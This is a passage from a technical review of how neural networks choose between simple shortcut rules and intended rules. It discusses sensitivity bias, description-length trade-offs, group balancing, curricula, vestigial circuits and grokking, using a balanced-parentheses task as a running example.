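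The first experiment used untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights. When the weights came from a wide range, such as −10 to 10, the transformers were heavily concentrated at very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were much less so, but were still less sensitive than random functions. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Low-sensitivity functions therefore take up a disproportionate share of a transformer's parameter space, which is consistent with the argument from random sampling.

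They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels, until the networks made no training errors. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both, which supports the claim about order. The transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, which supports the claim about the final function. Because the labels were random, this difference can't be due to one architecture being better at finding an underlying rule.

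The bias can be useful. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on rules that depended on only a few bits, with 10% of the training labels wrong. The transformers learned the rules almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

But a preference for low average sensitivity does not explain the results for parentheses. NESTED is much less sensitive than EQUAL-COUNT on uniformly random strings, so this preference should have made transformers favour NESTED more strongly than LSTMs did. Instead, only transformers learned EQUAL-COUNT. Average sensitivity may be unsuitable for data that are far from uniform, or an LSTM's ability to track depth symbol by symbol may matter more than its general bias.

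Peters and colleagues used the transformers' bias to trap them in a wrong solution. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the bits before giving the string to the network as input. A network trained on such data can learn either the rule that generated the labels or the best way to guess the label from a corrupted string. These are often different functions, and the second usually has lower sensitivity.

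In the trap, the target function is True if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and each bit flips with a probability of 20%. The figures below are this report's own calculations from that description. The best guess from a corrupted string is True if two, three or four of the bits are 1. This best-guess function is right on 62.4% of corrupted strings, compared with 62.0% for the target function, and its average sensitivity is about 2.6, compared with about 3.5. The two functions are almost equally accurate on the training distribution, but only the target function is always right on clean strings.

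The transformers moved towards the less sensitive function and failed on clean strings. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity. (Their abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula and the main text describe a reward for it.) At the right strength, this term enabled transformers to learn the target function. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data.

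The effect of the added reward is the best evidence that a bias towards low sensitivity held the transformers back. But the less sensitive function is also slightly more accurate on corrupted strings, so the ordinary loss would favour it a little even without that bias. The reward worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and Peters and colleagues warn that the method may fail on other problems. It did not help on a majority rule for which the two functions differed more in accuracy.

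### Results that do not fit a general preference

Hong (2025) looked for simplicity bias in decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most large language models, and did not find sufficient evidence of it. His master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers*, started from research showing that people learn a concept faster if it has a shorter logical description. He generated tasks in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and kept only the shortest program he found for each task. He then trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on each of 137 tasks and added up its loss over the whole of training, so a task that the network learned quickly had a low total.

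The total loss had no clear relationship with the program's width or its depth (the number of operations nested inside one another). The type of operation mattered more. Tasks whose programs selected positions to attend to had an average total loss of 2.83, compared with 1.83 for the other tasks, of which there were only 12.

The thesis is weak evidence against simplicity bias. The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on every task, and Hong notes that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a preference. The programs from which he selected the tasks were also unevenly spread in complexity, with only 23 of the 1,382 having a depth of three or less. He favoured tasks with varied outputs at every depth, which may have removed some of the easiest ones.

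The experiment also measures something different from most of the others. Each network had one task to learn, so the results show how quickly transformers learn different tasks, not which rule they learn when several fit the same data. Still, the higher loss on attention tasks suggests that a rule's difficulty for a particular architecture may predict learning better than the length of its description.

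The strength of the bias depends on the network's architecture and settings. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, spreading the initial weights more widely weakened the bias in tanh networks but hardly changed it in ReLU networks. Transformers favoured low sensitivity more than LSTMs did.

The parentheses experiment also shows that the two meanings of simplicity bias can identify different rules as the simpler one. Li and colleagues report that a network could settle on EQUAL-COUNT at about the same time as it mastered the training distribution, while networks that settled on NESTED often did so long afterwards. EQUAL-COUNT is therefore the simpler rule if simplicity means being learned first. If it means being the rule the network ends up with, the simpler rule varies, because weight decay favoured NESTED in two-layer networks and EQUAL-COUNT in one-layer ones. Li and colleagues are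 referring to these final outcomes when they say that the simplest rule depends on hyperparameters such as depth and weight decay. Depth limits which rules a network can easily compute, and weight decay keeps changing the weights after the training errors have almost gone, so neither the order of learning nor the final rule can be predicted from the training data alone.

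## How the amount and balance of data change the outcome

The rule a network learns also depends on how many training examples there are and how often the shortcut agrees with the label, even when the same rules are available and equally reliable throughout. Marty and colleagues derive the effect of the number of examples from description length. A complicated rule takes many bits to state but can save bits on every label, so it gives a shorter total description once there are enough labels.

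### When a longer rule pays for itself

The description length of a training set is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the bits for the labels that the rule leaves unexplained. If stating the rule takes L bits, the expected total for N examples is

L + N × (H + E).

H is the number of bits per label that would remain even with the true probabilities. E is the average number of excess bits per label, which arise because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones. Since H is the same for every rule, the cheapest rule is the one with the lowest value of

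L + N × E.

Plotted against N, each rule is a straight line that starts at L and has slope E. If a short rule has cost L₁ and excess E₁, and a longer but more accurate one has L₂ and E₂, the lines cross at

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (E₁ − E₂).

The short rule gives the shorter total description below this number of examples, and the long rule does above it. With only a handful of examples, the shortest description can be a list of the labels with no rule, which amounts to memorising them.

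E measures accuracy only on the training distribution, so a rule with a low E may still fail elsewhere. More data can therefore lead a learner towards the intended rule or away from it. Marty and colleagues test both possibilities with images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is 5 or more. The images come from two sources. In one, red digits tend to be labelled "5 or more" and green ones "less than 5", and in the other the colours are reversed. Colour alone is therefore informative only if one source is more common. Each image also has a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels. Each source has its own set of random watermark patterns, so the watermark reveals the source. A network that has memorised all the patterns can combine watermark and colour to get every training label right, but this method fails on images from a new source.

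The next table combines these cues in one example. The accuracies come from Marty and colleagues, I made up the description lengths of the rules, and I calculated the rest.

| Rule | Training accuracy | Excess bits per label | Bits to state | Cheapest with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 75% | 0.81 | 100 | under about 2,000 examples |
| Digit shape | 85% | 0.61 | 500 | about 2,000 to 7,400 |
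| Colour and watermark | 100% | 0 | 5,000 | over about 7,400 |

Only the digit rule still works on data from a new source. A learner that always chose the rule with the shortest total description length would adopt the digit rule at around 2,000 examples and drop it at around 7,400.

### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues tested the two switches separately. In the first experiment, there was no informative watermark, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, and the digit always did. In the second, the two sources were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and wrong labels limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy. Each source had 50 watermark patterns.

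They estimated L for each rule by prequential coding, which uses a network's errors as it learns. For this they used data in which only the relevant feature was informative. From these estimates, they predicted the dataset size at which each switch would happen. They then trained new networks on the original data at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

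In the first experiment, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. In the second, they relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark at larger ones. Marty and colleagues also varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns, from 1 to 100 per source. When colour was less reliable, networks switched to the digit at smaller dataset sizes, and a less reliable digit likewise made them switch to the watermark sooner. When there were more patterns to memorise, networks needed more data before they switched to the watermark. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for these switches had a correlation of 0.976, and Marty and colleagues report that they were also close in absolute terms.

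That is good evidence for the trade-off in these networks, which had two hidden layers and classified small images. Larger tests would take a lot of computation, because estimating L means training a network from scratch at each of many dataset sizes. Since L here reflects how quickly a network learns a feature, the experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when both are available. It is weaker evidence that networks are biased toward short programs. The networks also switched less abruptly than in the theory. Near a transition they used both features, while each of the theory's candidate rules uses only one set of features.

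Marty and colleagues reach the unusual conclusion that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network from learning an unreliable rule. When the unreliable rule is the simpler one, more data and more varied data both help. Variety helps because a shortcut that works in fewer training environments has a higher E. More varied gaps also helped in the copying task, although the midpoint rule stayed perfectly accurate there and only became harder to store.

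### What the parentheses data can decide

On the data of Li and colleagues, a model that predicts from the first symbol alone needs about 0.69 bits per label, while EQUAL-COUNT needs none. If EQUAL-COUNT takes 500 more bits to state, it pays for itself after

500 / 0.69 ≈ 730 examples.

Exactly how many bits it takes to state EQUAL-COUNT hardly matters. Even if it took 10,000 extra bits, the rule would require fewer bits in total after about 14,500 examples. I calculated these and the other figures here myself.

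Over all 200,000 training strings, the first-symbol model is about 138,000 bits worse, which is roughly the number of bits needed to keep FIRST-SYMBOL and list its mistakes. About 150,000 of the training strings begin with an opening parenthesis, and about 50,000 of those are False. Memorising that many exceptions takes far more bits than learning to compare two counts.

The data therefore rule out FIRST-SYMBOL as the whole rule, but they cannot distinguish EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED. Both have an E of zero, so the gap between their lines is the same at every N, and whichever rule is shorter for a given learner stays shorter. Since L depends on the learner, this could in principle explain why two-layer networks leaned towards NESTED and one-layer networks did not, but without a measurement of L for each architecture, the explanation only restates the result.

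"Equal counts and first symbol `(`" also has an E of zero, but it takes 36 characters in Python and EQUAL-COUNT takes 22, so a learner that minimised program length would never choose it, however much data it had. Yet eighteen networks answered the OOD strings as such a rule would. The trade-off explains why those networks had to learn more than the first symbol, but not why the first symbol still affected their answers, because it compares finished rules and leaves out how training reaches them. For the same reason, the figure of 730, which is a dataset size, does not predict when during training a network will stop relying on the first symbol.

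### When a more reliable shortcut helps

The path matters a great deal in Chou and Hoang's experiments. Their transformers judged whether the sum of five integers was odd or even, and the first integer's parity was the shortcut. The shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples in the earlier comparison of one and two layers, but Chou and Hoang also tried other values of this fraction, r. They counted a network as successful if it got every misleading test example right at any check during 15,000 passes through the 16,384 training examples. The table shows how many of the 30 random seeds succeeded.

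| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| One layer, two heads | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 20 | 23 |

The success rate for networks with two layers and two heads rose from 0% at r = 0.5 to 77% at r = 0.9. Almost all the one-layer networks still used the shortcut at r = 0.9.

For the two-layer networks, this is the reverse of what description length would suggest. At r = 0.9, the first integer leaves about 0.47 bits per label unexplained, or 7,700 bits for the whole training set. At r = 0.5 it explains nothing, leaving all 16,384 bits (own arithmetic). Learning the parity rule would therefore shorten the description most at r = 0.5, but none of the two-layer networks learned it there. That condition had no shortcut to follow, so they failed because training did not find the rule.

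Chou and Hoang suggest that learning the shortcut helps a network find the true rule. Once a network answers by the first integer, the examples that fit this shortcut push only weakly on the weights, as in gradient starvation. But at r = 0.9 the shortcut is wrong on a tenth of the examples, and those keep pushing. A network that relies on the first integer alone does best by giving the corresponding answer a probability of 0.9. An example that agrees with this answer then pushes with a strength of 0.1, and one that disagrees pushes nine times as hard, with a strength of 0.9. In general the ratio is r/(1 − r), which is 1 at r = 0.5.

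Each exception pushes harder on the shortcut, but the examples that agree with it are nine times as numerous, so the two groups' total pushes cancel out and a network can keep using the shortcut indefinitely. To improve, it needs a feature that picks out the exceptions, which in this task are exactly the examples whose other four integers have an odd sum. Chou and Hoang propose that a second layer gives the network room to learn the true rule while the first layer retains the shortcut, whereas in a one-layer network the rule and the shortcut compete for the same weights.

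Most of the internal measurements come from a companion task, in which the shortcut was the parity of the largest integer. At r = 0.9, exceptions produced 8.8 times as much gradient as other examples in the one-layer, one-head networks, close to the predicted nine. None of these networks succeeded. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the ratio averaged 16.8 but varied widely between seeds. Successful networks ended with less attention on the largest integer than unsuccessful ones.

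Chou and Hoang acknowledge that these are correlations and leave direct interventions to future work. The one-layer networks show that a ninefold ratio is not sufficient. The higher ratio in the two-layer networks could be a result of learning the true rule, because a network that is replacing its shortcut may fit the majority better. A more direct test would change how strongly the exceptions influence training while keeping the training examples the same.

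The success rates also include networks that later lost the rule. On the largest-integer task with r = 0.9, Chou and Hoang raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, and 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks still reached full accuracy at some point. Fifteen of those then fell back to nearly pure shortcut behaviour, and the other six kept the true rule. Weight decay therefore does not reliably work against shortcuts, although it eliminated the first-symbol group in the parentheses experiment.

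The effect of r is better supported than the effect of depth. When the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, a first-integer shortcut agreed with it a third of the time by chance. Two-layer, two-head networks never succeeded at that ratio, but 93% did when the shortcut agreed 15% of the time and 90% did when it agreed half the time, so a correlation in either direction helped. With remainders and the largest-integer shortcut, however, the best one-layer setting succeeded 50% of the time, and no two-layer setting exceeded 27%.

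### Balancing the groups

The usual advice for dealing with shortcuts is to weaken the correlation between the shortcut feature and the label. Researchers divide the training examples into groups by label and shortcut feature, and judge a network by its accuracy on the worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but only 60.0% on the worst group.

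Several methods give small groups more influence. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three for balancing classes: discarding examples from larger classes, sampling smaller classes more often, and giving smaller classes more weight in the loss. The last two are equivalent on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues instead used group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest.

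Group DRO did little by itself on some tasks. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves no group with a high loss for group DRO to reduce. Stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% with group DRO but lowered it to 25.0% with ordinary training. Early stopping also reduced group DRO's average accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%.

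Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found a related problem with weighting when they gave small groups extra weight and increased the size of the network. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%, although their average accuracy was better. Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions, because this leaves fewer examples to memorise than relying on a noisier intended feature would.

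A classifier can keep FIRST-SYMBOL and memorise the exceptions, which can be worthwhile when there are few of them. Giving the exceptions extra weight does not change how many there are to memorise. Discarding majority examples, which fit the shortcut, makes the shortcut less useful because it then saves less memorisation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that discarding worked much better than weighting in large networks. In their simulations, increasing network size no longer reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group once the groups were equal in size.

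Chou and Hoang point out that discarding majority examples moves r towards 0.5, which was the worst setting for most of their two-layer networks. But they did not test discarding, weighting or group DRO, and differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. In the photographs, a single part such as a bird's feet or a person's hair is informative by itself, whereas with balanced parity data, any four of the five integers carry no information about the label. The shortcut may have given the networks a first step they could not find otherwise. Balancing seems safer when a network can learn the intended feature without such a step.

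Balancing still does well on common benchmarks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which resampling and reweighting were competitive with more elaborate methods. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), retraining on a rebalanced Waterbirds dataset raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method had to estimate which images belonged to the small groups and flagged about twice as many as it should have, so the balancing apparently doesn't need to be exact, though this was one run on one dataset.

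Balancing the number of examples from each group has more varied effects than weakening a shortcut's correlation with the label. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A network that classified chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A network for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had seen none from it. Alloula and colleagues argue that the difference depends on how far apart the pretrained network represents the groups. They prove a limited version of this for networks in which training changes only the last layer.

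The parentheses data cannot be fully balanced. Grouping the strings by label and first symbol gives four groups, but the group of True strings that begin with a closing parenthesis is empty, because no nested string begins that way. If the other three groups are equal in size, the first symbol alone still gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. Removing every string that begins with a closing parenthesis would make the first symbol uninformative, but it would also leave no examples of how to classify such strings. Giving some strings extra weight cannot settle the choice between EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED either, because the training set contains no strings on which the two rules differ.

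### Simple cases first

A curriculum can change the order of the examples without changing their total numbers. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested this by having people learn to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The task resembles the first-symbol case in one respect, which is that a single feature usually gives the right answer. The bugs had three features with two forms each, which makes eight different bugs. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, or 75%, and the other two were exceptions.

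The 207 participants each saw 240 bugs in one of three orders. In the simple-first order, exceptions rose from none of the bugs in the first block to half of those in the last. The reverse order started with many exceptions and ended with none, and the third order mixed them evenly. Each bug appeared equally often in all three orders. Rubruck and colleagues then trained a small network on each participant's exact sequence. The table gives the share of people and networks whose final answers fitted the full rule, including the exceptions.

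| Order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases first | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Even mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions first | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The difference between 51.4% and 41.3% could easily be chance with 72 and 63 networks (own arithmetic). Accuracy on the exceptions is a more sensitive measure, and it was clearly higher with the simple-first order than with the even mixture, by about 7 percentage points. Accuracy on the other bugs was about 2 points lower with the simple-first order.

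The last block differed between the orders, so some of these effects might only reflect what the networks were trained on most recently. Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with the same mixed block at the end of each order. Starting with simple cases still helped, though less than before, and the reverse order no longer did harm.

Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit to how networks represent the bugs. Early in training, a network represents them mainly along the one feature that works for most of them, so the other features produce little activity and therefore weak gradients. Gradually increasing the share of exceptions helps bring those features back. In a second experiment, networks first learned a different task that depended on either one feature or a combination of two. Starting with simple cases then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature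 task and by 1.8 points after the two-feature task. When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer, the first task no longer affected the size of the benefit. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a correlation would be, at least in networks. A study of 1,027 people showed the same pattern in behaviour.

For the parentheses task, a comparable curriculum would start with the True strings and the False strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, since the first symbol perfectly separates these two groups. It would then add the False strings that begin with an opening parenthesis. The results for bugs suggest that this order might help a network learn to check the counts. They do not suggest that the network would stop using the first symbol, because people in the bug task could keep using the simple rule for the six bugs it fitted, and the test contained no unfamiliar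 bugs.

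## How a heuristic can survive after better rules are learned

Some of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks learned to tell equal counts from unequal ones, yet classified the OOD strings by their first symbol. Li and colleagues attribute this to a vestigial circuit. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation, and it is vestigial if the network used it early in training and still contains it but no longer needs it for accuracy on familiar inputs.

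### The evidence for a vestigial circuit

The hypothesis is that the network learns the first-symbol heuristic early, later learns a rule that classifies the training data correctly, and then suppresses the heuristic on in-distribution inputs without removing it. On out-of-distribution inputs, the suppression would fail and the heuristic would determine the output.

The networks in the FIRST-SYMBOL group clearly follow the first symbol on OOD inputs, and their ID accuracy shows that they also learned something better. The evidence about timing and suppression is less direct.

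Li and colleagues report that most one-layer networks seem to pass through a phase in which their OOD accuracy is close to 55%, the score of the FIRST-SYMBOL heuristic. Many of these networks later settle on EQUAL-COUNT. But the training histories include only points where ID accuracy was at least 99%. They are therefore evidence that the first symbol can determine a network's OOD answers for a while and then stop doing so, but they aren't evidence that networks relied on it before they could compare counts.

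An OOD accuracy of 55% does not prove that a network is following the first symbol, either. Li and colleagues could check answers to individual strings at only five saved checkpoints. At those checkpoints, one-layer networks with an OOD accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always classified strings by their first symbol, and Li and colleagues infer that the same was probably true at other times. Two- and three-layer networks also passed through this range, but their saved checkpoints showed that they had not learned FIRST-SYMBOL.

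The claim that the network suppresses the heuristic without removing it is the hardest to test, because nobody has isolated the circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives an example of how to isolate one. It treats a two-layer transformer as a graph of attention blocks, feed-forward blocks and an output, traces the routes that matter for a given behaviour, and tests whether models restricted to those routes still perform well. After minor alterations to the circuits, the restricted models kept much of their performance. Li and colleagues report no comparable test of the FIRST-SYMBOL networks, and their evidence for a leftover circuit comes mainly from weight decay.

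### Weight decay as a remover of leftovers

Weight decay should gradually remove a circuit that no longer lowers the training loss, because nothing counteracts the shrinking of its weights. The final networks fit this prediction, since FIRST-SYMBOL survived only among the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay. Some of those 30 did not follow it at the end, so a network can also lose the heuristic, or never learn it, without weight decay.

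The prediction draws on research into grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 30% of all possible pairs of inputs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They worked out the algorithm that the main network eventually learned, which represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds the rotations. The algorithm uses only five rotation frequencies, so they could separate its contribution to the output from everything else.

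Nanda and colleagues took two measurements throughout training. Restricted loss is calculated from only the part of the output at the five frequencies the general algorithm uses, so it measures how well that algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with that part removed, so it measures how well the network would do using memorised answers. The network memorised the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, but the loss on new pairs barely changed. It dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup. They conclude that weight decay removed the memorised solution because the general algorithm did the same job with smaller weights. Without weight decay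 or another form of regularisation, their networks never grokked.

The network trained on modular addition is a close precedent for a vestigial circuit, since its memorised answers persisted for a while after it had learned a better method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same kind of delayed cleanup in networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. But memorising thousands of answers takes a lot of weight, while reading the first symbol takes one attention head, so removing the first-symbol circuit would reduce the total weight much less.

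*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that two mechanisms can coexist. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97 after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the networks reproduced the wrong labels and still got nearly all the new pairs right. Neurons that take part in the general solution have periodic weights, so the researchers ranked the neurons by how periodic their weights were and removed them one at a time. Removing the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples but not on new pairs. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect.

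With enough weight decay, the memorising neurons almost disappeared. Training accuracy fell to about 65%, because the network gave the right answers to the wrongly labelled examples. With batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, the memorising neurons remained, but the network learned to scale down their outputs. This shows that a network can suppress a mechanism without removing it. However, the rescaling also applied to new inputs, whereas Li and colleagues' hypothesis requires suppression that works on ID strings and fails on OOD ones.

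Weight decay does not always make a mechanism more compact. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that modular-addition transformers formed a compact mechanism when they grokked, then spread the same computation redundantly over many equivalent parts as regularisation continued. A penalty on squared weights can favour redundancy. One weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while four weights of 1/4 have the same sum but a total penalty of 1/4. Weight decay therefore works against mechanisms that need large weights for what they contribute, and a redundant mechanism may not need large weights.

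Schiffman's finding complicates the use of weight decay as a test for leftovers. Li and colleagues apply the test to another kind of attention head, which they call sign-matching because it favours positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth. They argue that these heads are not remnants of an earlier rule because weight decay makes them more common, even though disabling their attention patterns makes deeper networks follow NESTED more closely. Given Schiffman's finding, this argument seems reasonable but not conclusive.

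The weight decay in the parentheses experiment may also have been too weak to remove a circuit. Nanda and colleagues used a form of weight decay that multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. With their values of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that the loss no longer supports shrinks to about 1% of its size during the 4,600 steps of cleanup. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, and their smaller non-zero weight decay was 0.001. Each network saw a million examples, so it took at most a million steps. If their optimizer applied weight decay in the same way, an unsupported weight would have kept at least 90% of its size (own arithmetic).

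Yet all 30 one-layer networks with that setting ended on EQUAL-COUNT, which is hard to explain by the slow erosion of an unused circuit. The calculation does not refute the hypothesis, because some optimizers add the penalty to the gradient instead, which can make it act much faster. But it is a reason to look for an explanation in which a small change in the weights is enough.

### A single rule with nothing to suppress

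The rest of this part is an own derivation. A network could compute the rule "equal counts and first symbol `(`" with a single score:

score = 2·s₁ − 10·[counts differ].

Here s₁ is +1 if the first symbol is `(` and −1 if it is `)`. The bracketed term is 1 if the counts differ and 0 otherwise. The network outputs True if the score is positive, and it assigns True a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

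| String | Source | Score | Answer | Probability of True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | ID, labelled True | 2 − 0 = 2 | True | 0.88 |
| `((()` | ID, labelled False | 2 − 10 = −8 | False | 0.0003 |
| `)))(` | ID, labelled False | −2 − 10 = −12 | False | 0.000006 |
| `())(` | OOD | 2 − 0 = 2 | True | 0.88 |
| `)()(` | OOD | −2 − 0 = −2 | False | 0.12 |

The first-symbol term is equally strong in every row. The other term outweighs it when the counts differ and is zero when they are equal. The same calculation therefore gives the right answer on every training string and FIRST-SYMBOL's answer on every OOD string, without suppressing the first-symbol term.

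The first symbol is also a natural part of this rule, which is NESTED with the depth checked only at the first position. A network that computed this rule would have learned the start of NESTED, and it would use the first-symbol term to compute its answer.

Trained networks contain useful parts that the standard solution to their task does not require, so an unexpected part is not necessarily left over from an earlier heuristic. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines two five-layer transformers trained on a copying task that takes two look-ups in a row. A procedure that removed unneeded parts one by one kept the four that the standard solution requires, plus a few others that raised accuracy further.

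In the parentheses task, the first-symbol term could persist because it raises confidence on the training examples. To see how, give the score a constant term b and let the other weights vary:

score = b + a·s₁ − c·[counts differ].

Every True training string begins with `(`, so its score is a + b. Raising either a or b makes the network more confident on these strings. On OOD strings that begin with `)`, the score is b − a. As long as a + b is positive, the network follows FIRST-SYMBOL on these OOD strings if a > b, and EQUAL-COUNT if b > a.

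Ordinary training on the logistic loss favours a. True strings push a and b up equally, and False strings that begin with `(` push both down equally. False strings that begin with `)` push b down and a up. If all three weights start at zero and there is no weight decay, a therefore stays above b however long training lasts. This small model always follows FIRST-SYMBOL on the OOD strings, although some of the real one-layer networks without weight decay did not. Unlike the model, a real network must first learn to extract the first symbol and compare the counts, and how quickly it learns each could change the result.

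The same model gives another explanation for the effect of weight decay. Suppose the network needs a fixed total a + b to be confident on the True strings. The constant b is easy to produce, while the first-symbol term a needs an attention head that singles out position 1. If weight decay therefore penalises a k times as heavily as b, the total penalty is k·a² + b², which is lowest when b = k·a. For any k above 1, weight decay then pushes the network towards EQUAL-COUNT. The network's answers on all the OOD strings that begin with `)` change as soon as b exceeds a, so a small shift in weights could take its OOD accuracy from 55% to 0%. Weak weight decay would be more likely to cause such a shift than to erode a whole circuit. This would also explain why some networks pass through a phase at 55%.

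### How to tell the two explanations apart

On strings with unequal counts, suppressing the heuristic is nearly the same as outweighing it, but strict suppression would remove the first symbol's influence on the score, which can be measured. For example, `((()` and `)(((` contain the same symbols in a different order, and the score above gives them −8 and −12. If the network fully suppressed the first symbol whenever the counts differed, the two scores would be equal, apart from any other effect of order. Both answers are False either way, so the difference would show up in the network's confidence but not in its accuracy.

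The explanations differ more clearly on the True training strings. Suppose the final calculation uses only the first symbol and the count comparison. `(())` and `)()(` both have equal counts of the two symbols, so a network that accepts one and rejects the other must be using the first symbol on both, including the training string `(())`. To suppress the heuristic only on nested strings, the network would need more information about the order of the symbols.

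Ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, could test this directly. A researcher could replace the first-symbol signal with its average over the training data, which is 0.5 because s₁ is always 1 for True strings and averages 0 for False ones. In the worked example, the score for `(())` would fall from 2 to 1 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.73, but every training string would keep its label. All the OOD strings would get a score of 1, so the network would follow EQUAL-COUNT. If the circuit is a leftover that the network suppresses on ID strings, the same ablation should change the OOD answers but barely affect ID confidence.

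Patching would be a stronger test. It replaces a signal inside the network with the corresponding signal from another input. If a researcher runs the network on `(())` but inserts the first-symbol signal from a string that begins with `)`, the score in the worked example changes from 2 to −2 and the network rejects a properly nested string. A network that suppressed the heuristic on this string would still accept the string.

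Experiments on modular addition show why such tests should record confidence as well as accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of 433 neurons with simpler formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing the connection that bypasses the feed-forward network almost quadrupled the loss, but accuracy still did not change. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares the general and memorising circuits by how much each adds to the correct answer's score, because the circuits' weights cannot be measured directly. The same comparison for parentheses would show how much of the score on a True training string comes from the first symbol.

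Settling the timing would require new training runs with frequent checkpoints before ID accuracy reaches 99%. If a network relies on the first symbol before it can count, most of its early ID errors should be on False strings that begin with `(`. That result would support the first step of the vestigial-circuit hypothesis, but it wouldn't rule out the combined rule, which could develop in the same order.

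The main practical difficulty is isolating the first-symbol signal, because the first symbol also contributes to the count. Changing it in the input makes equal counts unequal. A single attention head may also carry both signals, in which case researchers would have to find the part of its output that depends on the first symbol and change it without disturbing the part that compares the counts.

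## Detecting shortcuts from the data and from a model's answers

Ablation and patching require access to a network's internals, but people without that access can still look for shortcuts in the training data or in a model's answers. The data can show that a shortcut is available, meaning that the feature it relies on helps to predict the training labels. To find out whether a model uses the shortcut, they can test whether that feature influences its answers. The first symbol was equally informative for all 270 transformers that Li and colleagues trained, but only 18 followed it on the OOD strings, so analyzing the data alone could not have identified those 18.

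### Label statistics for single features

The cheapest check is to count how often each feature occurs with each label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turn this into a statistical test. If a feature occurs in n examples and a fraction p̂ of them have a certain label, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the fraction to expect if the feature carried no information. Some features will reach a fairly high z by chance when a researcher tests thousands of them, so the threshold has to rise with their number. For the 28,000 words in one dataset, Gardner and colleagues' correction works out at a z of about 5 (own arithmetic, like the figures for parentheses in the rest of this section).

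In the parentheses data, two-thirds of the roughly 150,000 training strings that begin with an opening parenthesis are True. With p₀ = 1/2, z is

(2/3 − 1/2) / √(0.25/150,000) ≈ 129.

The 50,000 strings that begin with a closing parenthesis are all False, which gives a z of about 224 for that label. About 225 such strings would have been enough to reach a z of 5. On average, the first symbol provides 0.31 of the 1 bit needed to identify the label.

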